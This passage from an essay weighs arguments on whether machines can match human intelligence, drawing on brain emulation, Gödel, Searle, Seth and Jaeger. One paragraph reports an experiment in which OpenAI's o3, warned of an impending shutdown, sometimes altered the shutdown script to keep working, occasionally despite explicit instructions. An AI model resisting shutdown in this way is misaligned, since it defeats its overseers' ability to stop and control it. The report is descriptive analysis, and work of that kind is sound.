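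Turing analysed what a person can calculate by following rules, which does not prove the claim about physics. Nature could in principle contain processes that no such procedure can approximate. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards constructed a wave that starts in a computable state and later reaches one that no computer can calculate. The starting state is so contrived that few people expect it to occur in nature, but the example shows that whether physics is computable is an empirical question.

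The computing resources required are a bigger problem. An exact description of $n$ two-state quantum particles generally takes $2^n$ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody will simulate a brain that way on an ordinary computer, so modellers use coarser quantities such as voltages and concentrations. Most of the disagreement over copying brains is about how much detail they can leave out.

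### Chalmers's emulation argument

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) gives a step-by-step argument for copying a brain. He defines emulation as simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
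3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Conclusion: absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, and "defeater" to mean anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. He defines a machine as a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways, and points out that every organ other than the brain appears to be one.

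Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so the step from emulation to AI follows almost by definition, and Searle's doubt about whether an emulation would understand anything does not affect it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that people will be able to emulate a brain. Chalmers gives two reasons for this claim: simulating a machine's microphysics closely enough will emulate the machine, and scientists keep getting better at simulating biological systems, with no limit in sight. The first reason shows that emulation is possible in principle, but simulating a brain in that much detail would take more computing power than anyone could provide. The forecast depends on the second reason, and on the hope that a much coarser simulation will be good enough.

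Even a fully successful brain emulation would support only the claim that machines can match human intelligence. Chalmers notes that, beyond a certain point, making an emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Exceeding human intelligence would require something else, such as faster hardware, many emulations working together, or changes to the emulated brain.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

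Emulation copies a brain all at once, but philosophers have also imagined replacing one gradually. In 1980 Zenon Pylyshyn described a person whose neurons are swapped one by one for computer chips, and Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, mentions gradual replacement as one way people might eventually leave their biology behind. Philosophers usually use the thought experiment to ask whether consciousness would survive, but it can also be applied to behaviour alone.

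1. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a device that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron would have done.
2. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so they do what they would have done anyway, and so do the muscles.
3. The brain as a whole still behaves as it did, so the surgeon can repeat the operation on another neuron with the same result.
4. After about 86 billion operations no neurons are left, and the person still talks, plans and does mathematics as before.

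The reasoning is valid, but its conclusion depends largely on whether such a device could exist. Besides sending electrical pulses, a neuron releases and absorbs chemicals, reacts to hormones, grows new connections and exchanges signals with glial cells. A device that did all this in the same space might have to be very like a cell. It would also match the neuron only in the conditions its designers had planned for, so a fever, an anaesthetic or a hospital scanner might affect it differently.

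A half-replaced brain is harder to build than a fully replaced one. A device next to a living neuron has to release real glutamate, a chemical that carries signals across synapses, because the neuron's receptors respond to the molecule itself. Two neighbouring devices could instead pass each other a number that represents the glutamate. A complete emulation therefore needs real chemistry only where it connects to a living body, if it does. It still has to calculate the effects the chemicals would have had.

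### How far emulation has come

Modellers can measure how far the switches of 1943 fall short of a single neuron by training an artificial neural network to predict the neuron's output from its inputs and counting the layers it needs. *Dendrites and Efficiency* recounts that Poirazi and Mel needed two layers in 2003, one for the branching dendrites, which receive the cell's inputs, and one for the cell body. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London set a harder test by training a network to predict the output of a rat's cortical neuron millisecond by millisecond. It needed five to eight layers, but a single hidden layer was enough when they removed the neuron's NMDA receptors.

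Human neurons are even harder to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares networks of several depths, each with 128 units per layer. At every depth, the networks imitated the human cell less accurately than its rat counterpart, probably because human cells have larger, more complicated dendrites and respond more steeply through their NMDA receptors. In both studies, the networks imitated a detailed computer model with fixed synapses, not a living cell that learns. So a cortical neuron is much more complicated than a switch, but ordinary artificial units can reproduce at least the fast part of the best models' behaviour.

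Copying a whole nervous system has gone more slowly, and a wiring diagram is not enough by itself to do it. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. But according to *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), simulation of its whole brain has only recently begun to work, imperfectly and for a limited range of behaviours.

Fruit flies have become the main test case because biologists now have a connectome, a map of the neurons and their synapses, for the entire adult nervous system. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes two models from before there was a full map. They included only 14 to 15 per cent of the fly's neurons and could predict little about what particular neurons would do. Their builders had to guess many of the connections from how close the cells lay to each other. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues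 built a better model from a full map of the brain, using leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and setting the strength of each connection by counting synapses. Their model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, extended this method to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and put the resulting 172,433-neuron network into a simulated body without training it. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in a set of walled arenas. A network with the same number of connections per neuron but shuffled partners reached 18 per cent. When they replayed the same leg commands with the senses switched off, the fly reached 2 per cent.

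Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose role in living flies is already known, and seven passed. In one failure, the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump, could not drive the motor neuron for the jump. In a real fly, the two cells are coupled by direct electrical contacts called gap junctions, which the map leaves out. Once the researchers added the connection by hand, the motor neuron responded. In another failure, an odour activated 68 per cent of the model's Kenyon cells, which help a fly to learn about odours, against 5 to 10 per cent in a living fly. To reduce this figure, they had to cut the output of one class of synapse to about 15 per cent of the strength that the map implied.

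Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, gives good reason to be cautious about the navigation result. He ran two complete fly nervous systems, one female and one male, in simulated bodies. Both flies extended the proboscis, the feeding tube, when sugar touched their mouthparts, and both resisted when he pushed a leg joint. But neither could hold itself up, coordinate six legs or fly stably without engineered controllers. He then rebuilt a published odour-navigating fly whose description matches the one by Minnick and colleagues. A hand-written rule did the steering, and the network supplied only a single number for how attractive the odour was. The shuffled networks presumably failed because they supplied a bad number, not because they had lost a navigation circuit. He also cites a critique in which a worm's connectome steers a fly's body with the help of a trained decoder.

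Some of his other results favour the idea that organisation matters more than material. When he replaced the simulated muscles with motors and other engineered actuators, the leg reflex survived in 39 of 40 settings. The feeding response survived when he shuffled connections among neurons of the same type but disappeared when he shuffled them across types, so it does not depend on exactly which cell connects to which. Shuffling the number of synapses in each connection nearly silenced the response, so it does depend on those numbers.

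The same kind of model also runs on very different chips. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) uses a processor with circuits loosely modelled on neurons, and *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a network of 166,700 neurons on a single reconfigurable chip. These results show the undisputed point that the models do not depend on their substrate, but they do not establish that the models include everything a fly does with its brain.

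A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as a fly's, and nobody has mapped the human brain's wiring. The fly models have reproduced reflexes, rhythms and commands while leaving out most of the chemistry. When modellers have traced a failure to its cause, as with the missing gap junctions, the missing feature has been one they could add to a simulation. They don't yet know what the models of six-legged walking are missing.

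### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Some critics think the missing part could never go into a computer. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued this in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two later books. They start from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine can apply.

1. Suppose that a machine could prove every truth about whole numbers that human mathematicians can. Its results would be the theorems of some formal system, F.
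2. Gödel showed how to write a sentence G about whole numbers which amounts to the statement "F does not prove G".
3. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then F does not prove G.
4. That is what G states, so G is true, and a mathematician who follows the reasoning can see that it is true.
5. The mathematician therefore knows something that the machine cannot prove, so no machine can match human mathematicians.

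The usual reply, which Putnam made in 1960, is that the mathematician has shown only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. Consistency may seem obvious for a short list of familiar axioms, although Gottlob Frege thought his own axioms were consistent until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. A system that described everything human mathematicians can do might be enormously long, and nobody could tell by inspection whether it was consistent.

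In his 1994 version, Penrose tries to get around this. If I am the system F and I trust my own mathematical methods, then I believe that F proves only truths. I can then work out a Gödel sentence for F together with the assumption that I am F, and see that it is true although that combined system can't prove it. This contradicts the assumption that I am F. Chalmers answered in 1995 that the contradiction comes from assuming that we know our own reasoning to be sound. Any reasoner certain of that would reach a contradiction, whether or not it was a machine. Mathematicians make mistakes and correct them, and machines can too.

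The argument from Gödel's theorem also concerns an ideal mathematician with unlimited time, whereas a real person receives a finite amount of distinguishable information in a lifetime and produces a finite number of words and movements. In principle, a finite table could list the person's response to every possible input, like Block's imaginary conversation machine, and anything a finite table can list is computable. A non-computable ingredient could still matter in practice if it let brains do with few resources what a computer could do only with an impossibly large table, but Gödel's theorem gives no evidence that brains have such an ingredient.

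*Minding the gap between artificial and human computers* (Kirkpatrick, 2025) makes a newer argument of this kind, pointing to mathematicians who prove theorems outside the logic of artificial computers and to neurons with functions more complex than a transistor's. Goodstein's theorem is a well-known example of a theorem that one formal system cannot prove. It says that certain sequences of numbers grow enormous but always eventually reach zero. The standard axioms of arithmetic cannot prove it, but the axioms of set theory can, and a computer can check that proof as easily as any other. A neuron's function can also be far more complex than a transistor's and still be computable.

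### Microtubules and quantum physics

If the brain does something no computer can do, some physical part of it must be responsible. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed microtubules, which are hollow protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. They suggested that the proteins in a microtubule can enter a quantum superposition, in which they have two shapes at once. On their theory, gravity ends the superposition after a time of about $\hbar/E$, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $E$ is a gravitational energy that grows with the amount of mass whose position differs between the two shapes. Penrose believes the outcome is not computable. A computer can calculate the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics, however slowly, so the proposal requires new physics as well as quantum effects in the brain.

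Warm surroundings destroy such superpositions through collisions and electrical forces, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that this would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds for a microtubule and 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron that is both firing and not firing. Thinking takes thousandths to tenths of a second, so even the longer time is at least ten billion times too short. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different superposition from theirs, and they recalculated the time as 10 to 100 microseconds. That is still shorter than a nerve impulse. The theory requires tens of milliseconds, which they reached only by assuming extra shielding inside the cell. Microtubules also occur in plants and yeast, so their presence alone cannot explain mathematical insight.

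If Penrose were right, an ordinary computer could not copy a brain, but another kind of machine might. Chalmers points out that Penrose still treats the brain as a mechanical system, and that nothing prevents people from building artificial systems that use the same quantum processes. To rule out machines altogether, a critic would also have to show that only living tissue can produce those processes, and Gödel's theorem has no bearing on that.

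### Whether function comes apart from molecular detail

Another objection is that, although brains are ordinary physical systems, what they compute cannot be separated from what they are made of. Milinkovic (2026), in *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, summarises biological computationalism, a version he developed with Jaan Aru, in which "the algorithm is the substrate". On this view, computation in brains has three features that conventional computers lack. It is hybrid, since sudden events such as nerve impulses both shape and depend on continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. It is scale-inseparable, meaning that no clean line divides the program from the hardware, because ion channels, dendrites, circuits and the whole brain all affect one another. Finally, tight energy limits shape how the brain learns and what it can represent.

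Being hybrid does not seem to be much of an obstacle. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron already combines a continuous voltage with sudden firing, and a computer can simulate it to any desired precision. A modeller can add an energy budget as one more quantity. Scale-inseparability is a more serious obstacle. If every level affects every other, modellers cannot safely stop adding detail at any level, and each further level multiplies the work. This makes a copy harder, perhaps enormously so, but not impossible.

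Milinkovic says his is not a "biology or nothing" argument, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) likewise reads the theory as allowing non-biological materials that reproduce the same style of computation. He also grants that digital systems can become more capable. His main subject is consciousness, and even there *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that he and Aru have not shown why their three features should be essential rather than accidents of biology. Nor have they shown that the features are essential to intelligence. If the theory is right, a faithful copy of the brain's organisation will require a new kind of hardware.

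Fine-grained functionalism leads to a similar conclusion. Functionalists have to decide how finely to describe the causes and effects that define a mental state. The philosopher Rosa Cao argued in 2022 that neurons do much of their work through chemistry, and that each one has a suite of chemical sensors. If a description has to include all those causes and effects, few things other than neurons will fit it. The philosopher Chirimuuta takes up Cao's point in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* and adds that reproducing the chemistry seems to be the only efficient way to reproduce the sensors.

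Moving a mind to another material can also stop it from maintaining the hardware it runs on. Someone who feels cold in bed pulls up a blanket, which protects the cells that detected the cold. A perfect simulation of that person would pull up a simulated blanket, which would not change the computer's temperature. This is a real but small disadvantage, because an engineer could fix it by telling the simulated person about the computer and connecting a thermometer.

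Other critics have attacked Putnam's evidence. In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that he described psychological states coarsely, so that an octopus and a person can both be hungry, but described brain states so finely that no two species could share one. Neuroscientists match up brain areas in monkeys and people despite many differences in detail, partly by what those areas do. If brain states are described as coarsely as psychological states, much of the apparent variety disappears.

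Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, like Piccinini, count a difference in material only if it changes how the job gets done. They think that by this rule, clear natural examples are rarer than philosophers have assumed.

These criticisms of the inference from octopuses are fair, and they leave strict substrate independence with less support from nature than Putnam thought. But they are weak evidence against machine intelligence. Evolution had only living cells to build with, so natural brains would all be made of cells whether or not other materials could work.

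### Practical medium dependence

Chirimuuta thinks that arguments about what is possible in principle have distracted philosophers from what anyone could build. She calls a system practically medium independent if it meets two conditions:

1. Someone could feasibly implement a formal description of the system in a fundamentally different material.
2. The description is rich enough to account for everything the system has been observed to do.

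A fundamentally different material means, for instance, silicon in place of living cells. Feasible means possible with resources people can reasonably expect to have, without imaginary technologies. Today's computers could feasibly be made from a different material, because engineers could build slower ones from other components to do the same tasks. She argues that this is not true of the brain. Today's artificial networks are feasible but leave out too much of what brains do, while a description that included all the relevant molecules might be complete but would take far too much computing to run.

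Chirimuuta's main argument is about efficiency. If a person signals with a forearm, a digital code with two positions, up and down, carries one bit. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, the same arm carries four bits, because 2⁴ is 16. The richer code makes better use of what an arm can do, but it is harder to transfer to an object that doesn't bend. Nervous systems use a lot of energy, so evolution favoured those that got as much signalling as possible from the chemistry already present in cells. A system that could move easily to another material would have to ignore most of the properties of its own, and she thinks evolution could not have sustained such inefficiency.

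The argument makes it likely that brains use a great deal of molecular detail, but a copy may not need to contain all of it. A copy needs the effects of the chemistry, which a short formula can sometimes reproduce. Hodgkin and Huxley, for example, summarised the effect of huge numbers of channels in a few equations. They predicted the speed of a squid's nerve impulse fairly well while knowing almost nothing about the molecular structure of the channels that carry the current.

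Evolution would also have favoured brains whose thinking does not depend on every detail, because brains have to keep working through fevers and the death of some of their cells. Most proteins in a synapse last for days or weeks, while memories can last for decades, so a memory cannot depend on keeping the same molecules. Chirimuuta accepts that neuroscientists have not settled how much detail a model can leave out, and she cites a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of visual cortex did surprisingly well. She also says nobody has worked out how much computing it would take to simulate the chemical signalling in a circuit. Without that estimate, it is hard to tell whether a copy would need a large but feasible amount of computing or far too much.

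If she is right, copying a brain in silicon is possible in principle but would take too many resources, and the only feasible way to build a humanlike artificial mind is with something close to living cells. In practice, that would defeat the first half of premise 3. Her conclusion applies only to "human-like" AI, by which she means a system that has the whole range of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's methods. She explicitly leaves open that artificial networks may develop, or already have, "an alien form of information processing" that people may wish to call intelligence.

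## Views that tie intelligence to living bodies without a vital force

Many people who reject vitalism still think that minds belong to living things. They accept that the brain is a physical organ, but they deny that a computer could have what a brain has just by running the right program. They disagree about whether the computer would lack understanding, experience, or goals of its own. Their views challenge the capability claim only if what the computer lacks would affect its performance.

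### Searle's Chinese room

Searle published his thought experiment in 1980 to attack what he called strong AI, the thesis that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He did not object to weak AI, the use of computers to model minds.

1. Programmers write a program that answers questions in Chinese so well that native speakers cannot tell it from one of themselves.
2. Searle imagines himself as the man in the room. With an English version of the program, plenty of paper and some filing cabinets, he carries out the same steps as the computer, so his answers are as good.
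3. He still understands no Chinese, and the computer has nothing that he lacks. So running the program does not produce understanding.

Searle argues that programs handle symbols by their shape alone, and that manipulating symbols this way never gives them meaning. The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov had told a similar story in 1961, about a stadium full of people who act as the parts of a computer and translate a Portuguese sentence none of them can read.

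According to the systems reply, the whole system of man, rulebook and filing cabinets understands Chinese, even though the man alone doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, although the whole system would then be inside him. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two minds that know nothing of each other, so his failure to understand Chinese wouldn't show that the second mind also fails to. Intuition is a poor guide here because the case is so remote from anything a person could do. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word. At one operation per second, the man would need more than 6,000 years to produce the first word of his answer.

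Critics who make the robot reply would give the computer cameras, arms and wheels, so that its symbols have some connection with the things they stand for. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot, where the camera's signals reach him as more symbols and the symbols he hands back move the arms. He doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before. Other critics proposed a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied that a man operating water pipes and valves could copy the same pattern of firing, but the pipes would lack the brain's "causal powers".

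John Searle used "causal powers" to mean whatever it is about the chemistry of brains that produces understanding, as the chemistry of a leaf produces sugar. He called human beings machines that think, and he regarded it as an open empirical question whether creatures with a different chemistry could think too. But he denied that a program could supply these powers by itself, just as a computer model of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

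Searle never identified these powers, and nobody could detect them from a system's answers. His Chinese room argument starts by assuming a machine that answers as well as a native speaker, so it cannot show that machines will fall short of people. A critic who wants to show that would also have to argue that a system without understanding must eventually give worse answers, which Searle did not do. The rainstorm comparison doesn't show it either, because a translation or a chess move can be correct whoever or whatever produced it.

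### Seth on consciousness and staying alive

Searle called his position biological naturalism. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) uses the same name for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He bases this claim on a theory of what brains do for bodies.

According to the theory of predictive processing, perception is a kind of guessing. The brain predicts the signals the senses will send, compares them with the signals that arrive, and uses the error to correct its prediction. An organism can also remove the error by acting. If a person's core temperature drops to 35°C, for example, the brain keeps predicting 37°C and the muscles shiver until the body warms to that temperature. Lowering the prediction to 35°C would also remove the error, but the person would soon die. Seth suggests that prediction may have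 evolved to keep bodies alive, and that emotions are conscious experiences of this kind of regulation.

The free energy principle, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, puts a number on the error:

$$F = -\ln p(o) + D$$

- $F$ is the free energy, which the organism keeps as low as it can.
- $o$ stands for the signals that arrive from the senses.
- $p(o)$ is the probability of those signals according to the organism's model of itself and its surroundings, so $-\ln p(o)$ measures how surprising they are.
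- $D$ is the gap between the organism's current guess about what caused the signals and the best possible guess. It is never negative.

$D$ cannot be negative, so an organism that keeps $F$ low also keeps its surprises small and stays in conditions where it can live. Suppose the model's expected temperature is 37°C, with a standard deviation of half a degree. If $D$ is zero, a reading of 36°C adds 2 to the free energy and one of 35°C adds 8, because the amount added grows with the square of the error.

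Seth traces this process down to single cells, which survive by continually rebuilding their own parts, a process biologists call autopoiesis. A car factory, by contrast, produces cars rather than car factories. He concludes that nobody can separate what a living system does from what it is, and that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense. He admits that the free energy principle is still in dispute and that his case may be "wrong altogether". The principle's formula does not include any particular material, and a thermostat also reduces the difference between an expected temperature and a measured one. Seth answers that a prediction algorithm captures very little of the living process. That may be true of experience, but using an algorithm does not make a forecast less accurate.

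His claims about intelligence are much more modest. He adopts Legg and Hutter's definition and takes intelligence to be what a system can do. He thinks that some forms of it may depend on a kind of organisation that only living things have. But because intelligence is about doing, he allows that a good enough simulation could count as having those forms too. At most, he raises the possibility that some of them might never be simulated adequately, and he doesn't name a task that would show this.

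Seth also notes that current AI is weak at some things people seem to do consciously, such as coping with new situations, judging how much they know, and learning from little data. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that engineers can provide the useful functions by means quite unlike the brain's, which would reduce the risk of creating a machine that suffers. A critic could instead take these weaknesses as a sign that the abilities require consciousness.

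Part of his evidence is that thinking is hard to separate from the upkeep of cells. For instance, some nerve impulses seem to protect the neuron that fires them from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A chip needs no such protection, but a silicon copy of a brain would still have to reproduce these impulses because other neurons receive them. A machine that only had to do the same intellectual work could leave them out.

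Silicon can become just as entangled. Seth describes how Adrian Thompson, in the 1990s, used a process like natural selection to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components were relative to the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, so Thompson tried evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures. This suggests that the entanglement comes from selection, which keeps whatever works, rather than from life itself.

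### Jaeger on goals and relevance

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger makes the claim about intelligence that Seth avoids. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) says general intelligence requires at least seven abilities: reasoning, solving problems, learning, using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, handling ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent knowledge. He thinks algorithms can reason, solve problems and, in part, learn, but cannot do the other four.

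He explains the difference by how organisms keep themselves in existence. Like a cell, a candle flame or a hurricane holds its shape while energy flows through it. But a cell's enzymes also make the parts it needs, including new enzymes, and every part of the process depends on the others. A cell that stops doing this dies. It therefore has a goal that nobody gave it, to stay alive, which makes things such as food and poison relevant to it. A program can sit on a disk for years without doing anything to preserve itself, and people supply its task, data and hardware.

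Jaeger also uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, such as a game of chess, where every problem is well defined, and large worlds, where most problems are not. The new head of a failing school is in a large world and has to decide what the problem is before trying to solve it. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general. To search for the relevant considerations, an algorithm would first need a well-defined list of candidates, and drawing up that list requires someone to know what is relevant.

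His argument comes down to four premises.

1. General intelligence requires judging what is relevant in situations that nobody has defined in advance.
2. Things are relevant only to a system that has goals of its own.
3. Only a system that makes and maintains itself has goals of its own.
4. Algorithms do not make and maintain themselves.

Conclusion: no algorithm has general intelligence.

Jaeger can therefore accept that algorithms outdo people at many tasks, including chess, Go, complicated scheduling and long mathematical proofs, and still deny that they will surpass people in general intelligence. The two claims are consistent, but if they are about performance, they require that machines never overtake people at some tasks. Otherwise machines could eventually overtake people at every task.

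The denial depends on premise 2, which is ambiguous. If "relevant" means "worth caring about", premise 2 is plausible, but premise 1 becomes doubtful, because a system might pick out the right facts without caring about anything. If "relevant" means "useful for reaching a goal", premise 1 is plausible, but the goal need not be the system's own. A lawyer can work out which of ten thousand documents matter to a case, even though the goal of winning is the client's. Jaeger could answer that the lawyer learned to judge relevance by living a life of her own, but that is a claim about how people learn, and machines might learn the same skill differently.

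His example of a bacterium also weakens the argument. A bacterium distinguishes nutrients from toxins by mechanisms that evolved. It needs no list of relevant chemicals, because natural selection has already removed the bacteria that reacted to the wrong ones. Training likewise removes the settings of an artificial network that give bad results, so it could solve the problem in a similar way. People choose what counts as success in training, whereas nobody chose survival as the test in evolution, but the origin of a goal makes no obvious difference to how well a system pursues it. For example, a program that picked its goals at random would have goals that nobody had given it, but that would not make it more intelligent.

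An experiment in spring 2025 bears on whether machines can judge relevance well enough in practice. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude had the goal of making a profit but no list of the problems that would come up. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but it also sold metal cubes at a loss, passed up an offer of 100 dollars for drinks that cost about 15, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Jaeger's argument would predict mistakes of this kind. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that newer models with better tools had largely stopped the losses, though people could still talk them into bad deals. This improvement is only moderate evidence against a fixed barrier, because Anthropic had also added procedures that supplied some of the missing judgement.

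Another experiment concerned self-preservation, a drive that Jaeger says machines lack. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit group, gave OpenAI's o3 model maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. In some runs o3 changed the shutdown script and carried on, occasionally even when it had been explicitly told to allow the shutdown. A likely explanation is that training had rewarded it for completing tasks. Jaeger could fairly say that the goal still came from people, but that goal led the model to take a step nobody had asked for.

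Jaeger has kept to his view. In Sheffield's interview with him, *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, he said that even reasoning models, which developers train further to work through problems in steps, only reproduce patterns. The notes to a July 2026 podcast episode, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, still list the ability to judge which problems are relevant as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. The most direct evidence on this comes from long, open-ended work in which people state an aim and leave the machine to find the problem. If Jaeger would also call success at such work reproducing patterns, no result could count against his view, and it would no longer be about performance.

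### Intelligence as the ability to survive

Another view defines intelligence in terms of life. In *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, Bruiger (2018) argues that people first formed the concept of intelligence from living creatures, whose intelligence is ultimately "the capacity to survive and breed". In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) shortens this to the ability to survive. He accepts that this makes all living things intelligent by definition, and adds that an artificial system that is not an organism has only the intelligence of its creators.

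Brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and Bruiger is right that they spend little effort on formal reasoning. But survival is a poor measure of what most people mean by intelligence. Neanderthals died out despite having brains as large as ours, and bacteria have survived for more than three billion years without brains. Deep Blue's skill at chess also doesn't seem to belong simply to its creators, since none of them could have beaten Kasparov.

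Bruiger warns that a single word can hide important differences. A baseball pitcher and a pitching machine both "pitch", and he thinks "thinking" may be just as misleading when applied to brains and computers. The warning is reasonable, because a pitcher also chooses throws that will fool the batter. But choosing throws is itself a task, and a machine can be tested on it too.

To test whether a dispute is only about a word, Chalmers proposes that the two sides stop using the word and see whether they still disagree. Replacing "intelligence" with "performance on any intellectual task" removes the disagreement with Searle. It also makes Bruiger's definition irrelevant, but leaves his conjecture that a machine may have to become a kind of organism before it can be as general and autonomous as its designers want. Seth's suggestion that some biological abilities may resist simulation also remains.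 Jaeger makes the boldest factual claim, that algorithms cannot compete with people on ill-defined problems. Researchers could test this by giving people and machines the same vague brief, such as making a struggling clinic run better, and having judges compare the results without knowing who produced them.

### Embodiment as a claim about learning

Most AI systems have no body, which is one reason to expect machines to do badly on such a test. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people seldom act by consulting facts and rules. Someone who crosses a crowded room relies on a skill they acquired by moving around in a body of a certain size with certain needs. He thought programmers could never write such skills down as rules, because every rule would need further rules about when to apply it.

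Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time, which consisted of hand-written facts and rules, although he underrated them at chess and lost a game to one in 1967. Artificial networks now learn from examples, so nobody has to write the knowledge down. His objection then becomes a claim about data, namely that some things can be learned only by acting in the world, or are much harder to learn any other way.

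Richard Held and Alan Hein tested a version of this claim on kittens in 1963. The kittens lived in the dark except for a few hours a day in a carousel, where one kitten walked and pulled another around in a basket. Both saw much the same things. The kittens that had walked used their eyes normally. Those from the basket didn't blink at approaching objects or stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, but they could do both after only two days of moving about freely in the light. So the kittens needed to move themselves, as well as see, to learn to use their eyes normally.

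Comparisons of children with language models suggest the same conclusion. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while large models are trained on at least 100,000 times as many, ten trillion or more. The AI researcher Yann LeCun attributes the gap to what children see. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at about two megabytes per second, the child's eyes have delivered more than 10¹⁴ bytes, about twice as much data as ten trillion words of text. But much of this visual data is repetitive, and sight is not essential, since people born blind know the difference between "glance" and "stare". Extensive movement is not essential either, since children with spinal muscular atrophy who have never been able to walk usually develop normal language and intelligence.

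Engineers can also give a machine a real or simulated body. In 2019 OpenAI trained a program to turn a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand completed the hardest scrambles about one time in five. In 2023 a team at the University of Zurich trained a racing drone in simulation, with corrections from real flights. The drone won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots.

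Experience in a simulated body can therefore carry over to a real one, though learning to handle a cube took 13,000 years of simulated experience. Simulators are less accurate for things like cloth, mud and human behaviour, so a robot may have to learn about those in the real world, where it cannot speed up time. All this could make training slow and expensive, but it sets no upper limit on what a machine can learn.

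Bruiger thinks none of these machines has a body in the full sense, because they do not depend on their surroundings in the way that makes events matter to an organism. Seth thinks robots that had to maintain their energy and structure could have a real, non-biological form of self-regulation, although they still would not produce themselves. It is unclear what this dependence would add to intellectual performance, since mathematicians reason well about prime numbers even though their survival does not depend on the answer.

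### When the charge of vitalism is fair

Some authors tie intelligence to physical features of living things and allow that people might build other systems with the same features. Supporters of machine intelligence sometimes call these views vitalism too, which is unfair. Such authors may be wrong about which features matter, but that would be an ordinary scientific mistake. Seth explicitly rejects "neo-vitalistic magic" and accepts that there could be living systems without carbon. Jaeger says that living matter differs from other matter in its organisation, not its ingredients, and predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

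Searle's causal powers are also physical, and he left it to neuroscientists to find them. Until someone does, "causal powers" is only a label for whatever produces understanding, much like Blumenbach's "formative drive". The charge of vitalism applies more strongly to an idea that Seth attributes to the biologist Michael Levin, that living material gives access to special regions of a "platonic space" of abilities. Without a physical account of how matter gains this access, the idea is hard to distinguish from Driesch's entelechy.

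The charge of vitalism is fair against anyone who holds that physics leaves an organism's behaviour open and that life then determines it. Jaeger sometimes comes close to this view. He writes that organisms break no laws of physics but "are not reducible to physics and chemistry either", because physical law does not predict what they do. He may mean only that predicting behaviour from physical laws also requires a description of how the matter is arranged, which is equally true of a computer. If he means that the laws and a complete description of every atom would still leave the organism's next movement open, by more than quantum randomness allows, then something else must direct the atoms, as Kelvin believed.

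## Doing the same intellectual work by a different mechanism

According to the second half of premise 3, a machine can do the brain's work even if it is organised differently. If this is true, the obstacles to brain emulation matter much less, because engineers don't have to copy the brain. This half is also easier to test, since machines of this kind already exist.

### Chess by search and chess by judgement

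A program like Deep Blue chooses a move by searching. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each of them, its own replies to those, and so on to a certain depth. It then scores the positions at the end and works backwards, assuming each side always picks its best move. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead for each side means examining 35¹² positions, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so this search would take it more than 500 years.

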